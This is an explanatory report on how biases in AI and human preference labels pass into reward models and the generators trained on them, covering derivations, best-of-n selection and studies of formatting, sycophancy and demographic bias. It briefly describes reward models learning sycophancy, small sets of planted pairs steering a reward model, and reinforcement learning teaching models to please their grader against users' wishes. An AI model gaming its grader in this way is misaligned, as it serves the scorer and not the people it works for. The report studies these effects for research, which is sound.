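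### Wrong conclusions from text annotation

A batch of labels can be highly accurate and still lead a researcher to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in social science, where researchers label texts and then test for differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it.

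In one study, researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the AI labels and again with human labels. They counted an AI-based conclusion as wrong if the AI labels showed a difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. These conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

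These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o reported a difference in 26.3% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%. Completely random labels produced false differences only 8.0% of the time. Systematic errors can create a false difference if they affect one group more than the other. For instance, if a model tended to label any sentence about tax as right-wing, the party that wrote more about tax would appear further to the right.

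Some of the 31% is less serious than it sounds, because a result counts as wrong even if its *p*-value only moves from 0.04 to 0.06. Errors were most common near the significance threshold. But in one task, some labels that scored 93% on weighted F1, a standard accuracy measure, still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human annotators also did not predict that AI labels would be reliable.

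When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no AI labels, false differences appeared in about 10% of cases, compared with 30–38% when they mixed human and AI labels without correction. The rate was lower partly because a small sample rarely has enough statistical power to detect any difference. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate fell to about 20%. Statistical corrections combining both kinds of label brought false differences down to about the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. These results support using human labels to check a batch, but 100 labels are too few to train a reward model, and correcting the training itself requires other methods.

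For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues could choose a model and prompt that produced a false one. A developer who tries many judges and prompts until one passes an audit runs a similar risk, because the one that passes may suit only that sample. The developer should test the chosen judge again on new pairs.

### Limits of the human reference

Human labels contain mistakes. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers for labels that made a reward model worse at predicting the labels in a trusted set. Annotators checked 100 of the flagged labels and found 47 to be wrong. Because this sample included only flagged labels, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably much lower.

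If the annotators share the judge's biases, the comparison is "silently wrong", according to *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026). The paper proposes a way to estimate how much the annotators' errors overlap with the judge's, but every real panel of judges in the paper failed the preliminary test of the method's assumptions.

Other disagreements come from taste. Zhu and colleagues tested whether professional designers disagreed at random, varied around a weak shared preference or formed groups with opposing preferences. The designers' rankings were more alike than chance on all nine criteria, about as similar as people's rankings of films or sushi. Agreement was roughly twice as strong on whether requested text appeared correctly as on colour harmony, so the human agreement used as an upper limit for AI labels should be measured separately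 for each criterion.

Zhu and colleagues looked for rival camps among the designers by counting cycles, in which a majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts, and the designers' rankings produced one on 6–15%, depending on the criterion. Rival camps can exist without creating cycles, although the researchers concluded that there were none because camps would create extra cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the majority always follows the larger camp's ranking, so no cycle appears. In each group of five, one designer regularly disagreed with the others, which could reflect carelessness or a minority taste. Keeping each person's label, and not just the majority's choice, lets a developer examine such cases.

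The annotators' backgrounds matter for the same reason. In at least their second round of labelling, Lyu and colleagues assigned images with Chinese or Hindi prompts or settings to annotators who knew the language and culture. In the saturation example, suppose half the annotators are under 30 and choose the more saturated image 60% of the time, while the older half choose it 44% of the time. The average is still 52%, and the judge's 70% is too high for either group. But if the younger group chose it 70% of the time and the older group 34%, the judge would match the younger group's overall rate. Whether its labels were biased would then depend on who the generator was meant for.

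The same broad public can give different answers depending on how a researcher measures preference. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. Four AI judges barely tracked those rankings, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18, where 0 is chance. Models asked to write more engaging answers added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But on the real platforms, answers with emotional appeal and memorable wording tended to get more votes, and those with explicit reasoning slightly fewer.

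Yet when 100 annotators saw an AI answer beside a human one, they picked the AI answer as the one they would like or endorse in 60.4% of comparisons, even though they could usually tell which answer a person had written. A judge could therefore pass an audit based on side-by-side choices but fail one based on votes. The two tests can't be compared directly, because the AI answers never appeared on the platforms and had no votes. Votes also depend on when an answer was posted and how many people saw it, and ranking answers within each question only partly corrects for this.

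The study covers only text, but developers of image models face the same choice between asking annotators which picture they prefer and recording which pictures users save or share. The audit should use whichever signal the trained model is meant to improve, and a developer who wants to improve both should check the labels against each separately.

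## How biased labels change a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model shows how much of an AI judge's bias a reward model learns, and why labelling more pairs doesn't remove it.

### How the judge's bonus enters the reward

Suppose people's preferences follow a reward $r^*$, and the AI judge shares that reward but adds a bonus $b$ to any image with a certain feature, such as vivid colour. Write $f(y) = 1$ if image $y$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The judge then picks A over B with probability

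$$P_{\text{judge}}(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B) + b\,[f(A) - f(B)]\big).$$

Now take many pairs just like this one, and let $q$ be the share of labels that favour A. If the reward model puts a gap of $d$ between A and B, its average loss is

$$\ell(d) = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d).$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - q$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$. Training therefore settles on the gap that reproduces the share of labels. With enough labels, $q$ approaches the judge's probability, and the best gap is the human gap plus $b\,[f(A) - f(B)]$. One reward function produces that gap for every pair at once:

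$$r_\theta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\,f(y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is any constant for the prompt, which cancels when two images are compared. The reward model has learned the human reward plus the judge's bonus. It can't separate them, because the labels reflect only their sum.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In that regression, $b$ is the coefficient on the feature. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates an AI labeller the same way. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the labeller's weights are the true weights plus a fixed shift in a random direction.

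In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a text reward model whose reward is a weighted sum of scores on 89 behaviours, taken from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The weight on each behaviour is therefore visible, whereas in most reward models it is hidden among billions of parameters. They had Gemma 3 12B rank answers using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights to its rankings. The weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. With Qwen3 14B as the labeller the weight was close to zero, and with GPT-OSS 20B it was negative.

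The derivation assumes that the reward model can detect the feature and that the judge adds about the same bonus each time. If the judge always picks the more saturated image, no finite reward gap can match its labels, because $\sigma$ never reaches 1. Training on such labels would keep widening the gap until the developer stopped training.

### A worked example

Take the heron prompt again, with image A in pale mist and image B under a blazing orange sky. Suppose people's reward for A is 0.4 higher, so 60% of them prefer it. Suppose also that the judge's bonus for vivid colour is 0.85, which means that when people are evenly split between a vivid image and a muted one, the judge picks the vivid one 70% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of

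$$0.4 - 0.85 = -0.45, \qquad \sigma(-0.45) \approx 39\%.$$

The reward model predicts that A will win only 39% of the time and ranks B higher, although most people prefer A. With 1,000 labels on pairs like this, A's share would be 39%, give or take 3 points. Using 100,000 labels would narrow that margin to 0.3 points without correcting the bias.

The table shows the effect of the same bonus on pairs where people agree more strongly, and compares it with the effect of an unbiased judge that reverses 20% of people's choices at random.

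| People who prefer A | Human gap | Learned gap with a 0.85 bonus for B | Predicted share for A | Learned gap with 20% random flips | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | −0.45 | 39% | 0.24 | 56% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.49 | 62% |
| 88% | 2.00 | 1.15 | 76% | 0.99 | 73% |

The bonus reverses the order only when between 50% and 70% of people prefer the muted image. On the clearest pair, it shrinks the gap slightly less than the random flips do. But pairs become closer in quality as generators improve, so the same bonus will reverse a larger share of them.

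### Random flips and position bias

If a judge reverses a random share $\varepsilon$ of people's choices, and $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, the gap shrinks but the better image stays ahead, as it did with judge R. However, the developer needs more labels. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from comparisons, proves that independent flips multiply the average training update by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ without reducing the variance of each label. To restore the signal-to-noise ratio, a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

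Uniform flips also shrink larger gaps more. With 20% flips, a human gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.0 and a gap of 4 to about 1.3, so two gaps of 2 no longer add up to one gap of 4. A single score per image can't match all three gaps, so the reward model's scores can only approximate them. The images still keep their order if every pair is compared equally often.

Judges may instead make most of their random errors on close pairs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this with a noise setting. Doubling the setting halves every difference in reward, so a pair that the labeller got right 90% of the time comes out right only 75% of the time. The differences still add up, because all of them shrink by the same factor. In a small simulated environment, the paper's training method coped with a 10% increase in the setting but did worse when the setting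 doubled.

Reward learning also tolerated a good deal of random error in other experiments. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Learning followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though the theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a text-only study, a reward model stayed close to its usual accuracy when 25% of its labels were corrupted at random. Its accuracy fell to about chance when all of them were corrupted, which suggests that corrupting a label meant replacing it with a random one. If so, some replacements would have been right by luck, and fewer than 25% of the labels were actually wrong.

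The same arithmetic shows why the order of the images should be random. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the reward of whichever image is on the left. If A is always on the right, the heron pair's gap falls from 0.4 to −0.6, and A's share of the labels drops to 35%. If the developer randomises the order, A gets the extra point half the time and B gets it the other half:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(1.4) + \sigma(-0.6)\big] \approx 58\%.$$

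That is close to the human 60%, and A stays ahead. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* likewise concludes that, for its own method, position bias adds variance but doesn't change the average update, as long as the order is unrelated to the content. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) does something similar in a proof, where it flips the order of candidates to make unequal error rates equal.

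Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also bias human labels by pushing many annotators' judgements in the same direction. If so, hiring more annotators would average out independent mood swings, but the shared shift would still enter the reward. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no experimental results yet.

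### How few biased pairs it takes

A reward model learns directly about a feature's bonus only from pairs whose candidates differ on that feature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a version of this for text. In pairs where one answer is true and the other agrees with the user, the annotators' overall preference determines whether the reward shifts towards sycophancy or away from it, provided that this preference is larger than the reward model's average error on those pairs. If such pairs are rare, a few biased labels can determine the direction of the shift.

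Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed this with text in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started from a dataset of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4 and removed every example with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They tested it on 200 pairs per format that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer 50% of the time.

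| Biased pairs added | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not tested |

The 0.7% dose was at most about 500 pairs, and a fifth of that produced most of the effect on lists. But the researchers had already removed every other example with a list, so the model learned about lists only from the added pairs. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other pairs would also have affected the bonus, and 500 biased ones would probably have mattered much less. The result applies best to features that are rare in the data.

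Without any filtering, the same kind of reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues compared two remedies. The first deleted every pair containing the formatting. The second trained the model to produce a quality score and a format score whose sum had to fit the labels. A penalty kept the quality score uncorrelated with the number of bold words or list items and pushed that correlation into the format score. Only the quality score is meant to serve as the reward.

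Bold text was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable, so the researchers grouped the formatted examples together and skipped the penalty for batches without any. The last four columns give accuracy on a standard test of reward models, excluding pairs whose outcome might have depended on formatting.

| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
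|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but also 57% of the data, and accuracy fell. The two-score method removed the bias with almost no loss of accuracy, but it works only for features that the developer has thought of and can measure. For images, these would include saturation but perhaps not a subtler style. The method is also meant to make the reward model indifferent to the feature, which is wrong if people really do like lists.

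### Correct labels can teach a bias too

A reward model can learn to favour an irrelevant feature of an answer even when every label is correct. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) used pairs of answers to maths questions in which the correct answer was always labelled as better. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they added a cue that set the correct answer apart. For one bias, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in a more conversational format and the wrong one in a more formal format. For the other, it lengthened the correct answer by repeating its content in different words. They then tested the models on unchanged pairs and on pairs with the cue reversed. This study was also text-only.

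When every training pair has the stylistic giveaway, correctness and style both explain the labels perfectly, so you can't tell from the labels which one made the winner better. The trained models scored above 99% on that data. Which one a model learns depends on which is easier to learn and on its earlier training.

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues proposed Con-J, a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict. To train it, they had a language model write several explanations for each pair and used DPO to favour those that ended in the correct verdict. Con-J was less affected by the biased data than an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. A version without explanations did about as well as Con-J on the unchanged test, but clearly worse on the reversed one when more than 20% of the training pairs had the format giveaway, or more than 33% had the padding.

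Ye and colleagues argue that having to explain a verdict ties the model to what it learned before it saw the labels. But the explanations are less reliable than this suggests, because training made the verdicts more accurate but less consistent with their explanations.

### Model preferences against human ones

Those two experiments planted the bias, whereas Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for biases that text reward models had picked up from ordinary training data. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote those answers again to remove it, so that both versions had gone through the same process. Three people judged each pair.

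On average, the amount of a feature in a response correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Structure was the only feature that people preferred about as strongly as the models did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, they favoured it 65.5% of the time. The team suggests that reward models magnify such small imbalances, but some of the magnification may come from how the researchers measured it. A 54.4% share corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18, but if two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model with that bonus will score the one with jargon higher every time. A small bonus can therefore produce a preference rate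 near 100%. This may also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' uncorrected reward model chose lists in 92.5% of pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo chose them in only 76%.

It can't explain the disagreements on jargon and vagueness, where the models went against the human majority more than half the time. The study also can't show whether AI labels were the cause, because the training data combined several datasets from different sources.

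To reduce the bias, the researchers added training pairs in which the answer with the feature loses. They took pairs where neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, keeping the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary ones. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. General accuracy hardly changed.

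Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so training on pairs in which the feature always lost pushed its bonus too low. A developer should therefore measure how much people prefer a feature before correcting a model's bias towards it.

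### Text shortcuts in reward models that see images

Reward models for multimodal assistants take an image, a question and an answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested whether they learn to use the image. They trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B, an open multimodal model, on three datasets built in different ways:

- GPT-4V labelled the answers in VLFeedback.
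- The creators of POVID planted false details in good answers to make the losers.
- People corrected a model's errors to make the winners in RLHF-V.

The researchers then trained the same models with the images removed. On new examples from the same dataset, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 points.

| Dataset | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
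| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

The wording of an answer was nearly enough to predict its label. In POVID, the planted errors were often descriptions irrelevant to the question, so a model could reject those answers without checking the picture. A text-only model remained accurate after the researchers balanced the test pairs by length, so length explained only a little of this. The problem isn't specific to AI labels, since text was just as informative in the dataset that people had corrected.

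The shortcuts failed on the other datasets. The models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The one trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues also split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model got the pair right. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong, so they were relying on many of the same cues.

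The remedy trains two reward models side by side, one with images and one without, and gives each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{image}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. Suppose the model with images is undecided, with a loss of 0.69. If the text-only model confidently predicts the label, its loss might be 0.13, and the pair gets a weight of 0.16. If it is confidently wrong, with a loss of 2.13, the weight is 0.76. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the text alone can't explain. The developer discards the text-only model at the end.

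This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The reweighted models were also better at picking the best of 64 answers on all three benchmarks tested, as judged by GPT-4o.

The method corrects a reward model that ignores the image, but it doesn't correct labels from an AI judge that ignored the image. If the judge wrongly chose the more informative answer without checking the image, the text-only model may well predict that label, and the pair then gets a low weight, which limits the harm. But the text-only model will fail to predict labels that are simply mistaken, and those can gain weight. When both the reward model and the text-only model give a label a low probability, the pair gets a weight of about 0.5, more than many correct but easy pairs.

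### When a reward model smooths out errors

A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. If a judge's mistakes follow no pattern that the model can detect, the model cannot learn to repeat them, and it applies the underlying preference to new images.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested both outcomes in 814 text-only training runs. They rewarded language models for answering factual questions correctly, with a smaller reward for saying "I don't know." The judge's verdicts served directly as the reward, without a reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

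One artificial grader used an arbitrary code to accept 35% of wrong answers. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised individual mistakes and learned nothing from them that applied to new questions.

Judges' errors about a whole category of questions did carry over to the trained model. Several judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered 187 questions of this kind that were not in the training set. In one test, the researchers varied only the verdicts on twelve correct training answers about such capitals and kept the rest fixed. The trained model refused to answer 5% of the 187 questions when they accepted all twelve answers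 and 90% when they rejected all twelve.

Smoothing and amplification can happen in the same model. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained on its verdicts turned this difference into a near-rule, refusing 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day states. The change barely showed in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, and a majority vote of five judges did not prevent it.

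Some developers try to use a reward model's resistance to learning bad labels to correct them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a study of text, revises labels that differ strongly from a partly trained reward model's predictions, on the reasoning that when few labels are wrong, the label is more likely to be at fault than the prediction. This works for scattered errors, but the predictions of a reward model that has learned the judge's bias will match the biased labels, so the method may flag correct labels instead.

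Starting from a capable model doesn't guarantee that a reward model will smooth out errors in its labels. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) examined videos that matched their prompts but had the lowest score for prompt match. According to the paper, the multimodal model used as the starting point could recognise the match, but training pushed the reward towards the wrong score. *R²LR* (2026) reports a related problem in image editing, where an AI judge had to compare an edited picture with a reference picture and sometimes guessed. Statistically recalibrating all 300,000 labels didn't correct the guesses, and the reward model's result for consistency with the reference fell from 0.717 to 0.710. Image-editing models trained without first filtering out the guesses produced visible flaws in style and structure.

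A more dependable approach is to make the feature hard for the reward model to use. Gaebler and colleagues injected gender stereotypes into labels for job recommendations and trained two kinds of reward model on them, one an ordinary neural network and the other a weighted list of behaviours. Language models trained with the neural reward gave more stereotyped advice as the amount of injected bias increased, and the effect spread to film recommendations. With the weighted list, the advice barely changed. The list includes a score for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the reward model could not directly favour the stereotype. It could still favour it indirectly, through other behaviours that correlate with the stereotype.

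For images, a developer can randomly vary the feature that the labels favour. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* randomly alters the brightness, contrast and saturation of each training image and adds noise, to make its reward model depend less on such properties. This should shrink a bonus for saturation whether it came from people or from an AI judge. It would also make the model less sensitive to any real human preference about colour, which matters for the heron prompt because pale mist and a blazing sky differ largely in colour and contrast.

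### AI and human labels for the same images

The cleanest test would be to train one reward model on AI labels and an identical one on human labels for the same image pairs, then compare their errors feature by feature. No published study of generated images appears to have done this. The VP-Score and VideoPrefer comparisons used more AI labels than human ones, and they reported accuracy but not the direction of errors.

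Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of AI and human labels for answers about images. Their reward model trained on GPT-4V's labels averaged 79.3% on two datasets unfamiliar to it, and the one trained on human corrections averaged 71.3%, but these averages come from different test sets. Both models were tested on POVID, where the worse answer is known because it contains planted errors. On that dataset, the model trained on GPT-4V's labels scored 89.5% and the one trained on human corrections scored 75.0%.

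The number of questions doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the reward model still scored 90.3% on POVID when the AI-labelled data was cut from 79,000 questions to 3,000. But VLFeedback has four answers per question and RLHF-V only two, so even the smaller set could supply up to 18,000 pairs, compared with about 5,000 from RLHF-V. The questions, images and answers also differed. In RLHF-V, the preferred answer is an edited copy of the rejected one, which may give a reward model less variety to learn from. The result shows that AI labels can train a reward model that transfers fairly well, but not how much of GPT-4V's bias the model inherited, because neither average separates the errors by feature.

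## How a reward model's bias reaches the model it trains

A reward model that adds 0.85 to the score of every vivid image changes the result of a comparison only when the two images would otherwise score within 0.85 of each other. But developers use reward models to select the highest-scoring images and to train generators to make more of them, and both uses increase the bias.

### Picking the best of n images

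In best-of-n selection, a developer generates $n$ images for a prompt, scores them and keeps the top one. Suppose image quality follows a standard normal distribution, half the images are vivid, and vividness is independent of quality. The reward equals the image's quality, plus 0.85 if the image is vivid. With an unbiased reward, the top image would be vivid half the time.

With two images, both are vivid a quarter of the time, and the winner is then certain to be vivid. Half the time there is one of each, and the vivid one wins with probability $\Phi(0.85/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.726$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner is therefore vivid in

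$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.726 \approx 61\%$$

of cases. The share keeps rising as the developer generates more images:

| Images per prompt | Winner is vivid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 64 | 89% |

This happens because vivid images are over-represented among high-scoring images, and more so as the score rises. Among images with reward $r$, the odds of being vivid are $e^{0.85r - 0.36}$ to 1, or about 1.6 to 1 at a reward of 1 and 9 to 1 at a reward of 3. A larger $n$ tends to raise the winner's reward, which makes the winner more likely to be vivid.

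A developer who monitors only quality could easily miss this bias. With 64 images, nearly nine winners in ten are vivid, but the winner's true quality still averages about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 under an unbiased reward.

### Why reinforcement learning does the same

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting version. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty gives each image the probability

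$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. In the example, vivid and muted images have the same spread of quality, so quality cancels out and the odds of a vivid image become $e^{0.85/\beta}$ to 1. Vivid images make up 70% of the output at $\beta = 1$, 85% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. Real training runs may stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

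The example is simpler than most cases because the bonus is the same for every image. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a more general condition. When optimisation is weak, the change in how often a trait appears is roughly proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. Under best-of-n selection, each candidate's weight depends on $U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of candidates it outscores. With 64 candidates, one that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of 0.53, and one that outscores 90% has a weight of 0.001. Strong selection therefore makes traits more common if they are common among the highest-scoring outputs, even if their average reward is low. The paper found that the condition for amplifying sycophancy held for a "nontrivial fraction" of benchmark prompts.

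Quality keeps improving in the example, but this isn't guaranteed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work showing that optimising against an imperfect reward can eventually make true performance worse, and that direct methods such as DPO have related problems. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can teach language models to please their grader, even when users or developers want something else.

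### When the transfer is wanted

The VisionPrefer dataset shows how strongly a labeller's values can affect a generator. Wu and colleagues removed GPT-4V's harmlessness ratings from the dataset, trained a second reward model on the ratings for the other three aspects, and used it to retrain the same generator. They then generated 1,000 images from unsafe prompts and used an automatic detector to count the unsafe ones. Unsafe images made up 4.4% of the output with the harmlessness ratings and 20.2% without them.

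The researchers wanted this transfer, since they had asked GPT-4V to rate unsafe images lower, but an unwanted value could pass through in the same way. Because GPT-4V gave most images the top score for harmlessness, a fairly small share of low ratings must have produced most of the effect. The test covered only unsafe prompts, so it can't show whether the generator also became too cautious on ordinary ones.

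Generators trained with two reward models based on human labels produced far more unsafe images, 21.1% for HPS v2 and 22.3% for PickScore. Yet on prompts from real users, people preferred the output of each of the three retrained generators to the original's at almost the same rate, about 58%, so an overall win rate would not have shown the difference in unsafe images.

In an older experiment, *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges by using DPO to train a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each judge's feedback. Five of the judges were multimodal models, and the sixth was HPS v2.1. People then ranked the six generators' images for 100 prompts per aspect, with 1 as the best rank. The table shows those rankings beside each judge's accuracy on the benchmark, excluding ties.

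| Judge | Accuracy on safety pairs | Generator's average safety rank | Accuracy on prompt-following pairs | Generator's average prompt-following rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 95.1% | 1.64 | 69.0% | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 1.89 | 62.5% | 2.50 |
| GPT-4V | 97.6% | 1.94 | 67.0% | 2.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.9% | 2.10 | 55.9% | 2.62 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 60.0% | 2.35 | 67.6% | 3.05 |
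| HPS v2.1 | 41.3% | 2.39 | 70.1% | 2.35 |

On safety, the generators ranked in nearly the same order as the judges that trained them. HPS v2.1 chose the unsafe image more often than the safe one, and its generator ranked last. HPS v2.1 was also the most accurate judge of prompt-following, and its generator ranked first on that measure. For the other judges, accuracy on prompt-following matched the generators' rankings much less closely. InternVL-Chat was more accurate than GPT-4o, for example, but people ranked InternVL-Chat's generator last.

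Small gaps in this table may be due to chance, and the judges are long out of date. The rankings also depended on the training method. When Chen and colleagues replaced DPO with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method for image generators, the average rank of the generator trained on Claude's feedback worsened from 3.00 to 5.17, while that of the generator trained on GPT-4o's feedback only slipped from 2.20 to 2.28.

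### Biases that came from human labels

HPS v2.1 learned from people's choices, so AI labelling doesn't explain its poor record on safety. Some of the clearest evidence of demographic bias in image reward models also comes from models trained on human labels. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited six scorers, three of which (PickScore, ImageReward and HPS) learned from human preference labels.

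| Scorer | How it scores an image | A shift or disparity the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Trained on website users' choices | Unsafe images rose 19 points for women and 7 for men |
| ImageReward | Trained on annotators' rankings | 76.1% of non-White subjects became White |
| HPS | Trained on annotators' rankings | 89.2% of non-White subjects became White |
| CLIP | Measures how well image and text match | 36.2% of non-White subjects became White |
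| LAION Aesthetic | Rates attractiveness without the prompt | Unsafe images rose more for women with one generator |
| VQAScore | Uses a model's probability that the image shows the text | White subjects ranked highest for positive descriptions, but much lower for negative ones |

The shifts in the first five rows come from ReNO, a method that adjusts the generator's random starting noise without changing its parameters. At each step, ReNO changes the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score. This is closer to an efficient version of best-of-n selection than to training, so the audit shows which way each reward shifts an image, but not what a generator would learn from it.

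To measure sexualisation, the researchers used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", varying the person's gender and race and the activity. They ran an automatic classifier on images generated before and after optimisation and counted any result other than "neutral" as unsafe. They also measured skin exposure, the share of the visible person that is bare body skin. PickScore raised both measures most. The unsafe rate rose 2.7 times as much for women as for men, and skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much. With one of the three generators, the unsafe rate rose by 25 percentage points.

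The researchers measured changes in race and gender using prompts that named only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for starting noise that would produce a particular kind of person from the prompt, such as an Asian woman, then ran ReNO and classified the result. The classifier compared each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, and chose the closest group. With either ImageReward or HPS as the reward model, more than 80% of Black subjects became White, while White subjects overwhelmingly stayed White. More than 39% of women became men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

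When the researchers ran ReNO in reverse, to lower the score, non-White subjects mostly kept their race, and HPS and ImageReward made more subjects Black. The generator's own bias wouldn't produce this difference by itself. Because the starting noise was artificial, a generator that usually draws doctors as White men might return to doing so after any change to the noise, but that would happen whether the score was being raised or lowered.

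The gaps between scorers are harder to interpret. The audit used ReNO's default weights, which multiply HPS by 5, ImageReward by 1 and CLIP by 0.01 because their scores have different ranges. Some of the difference between 89.2% and 36.2% may therefore reflect how strongly each reward influenced the optimization. The classifier also relied on a version of CLIP, so it may share biases with CLIP and with scorers built on it.

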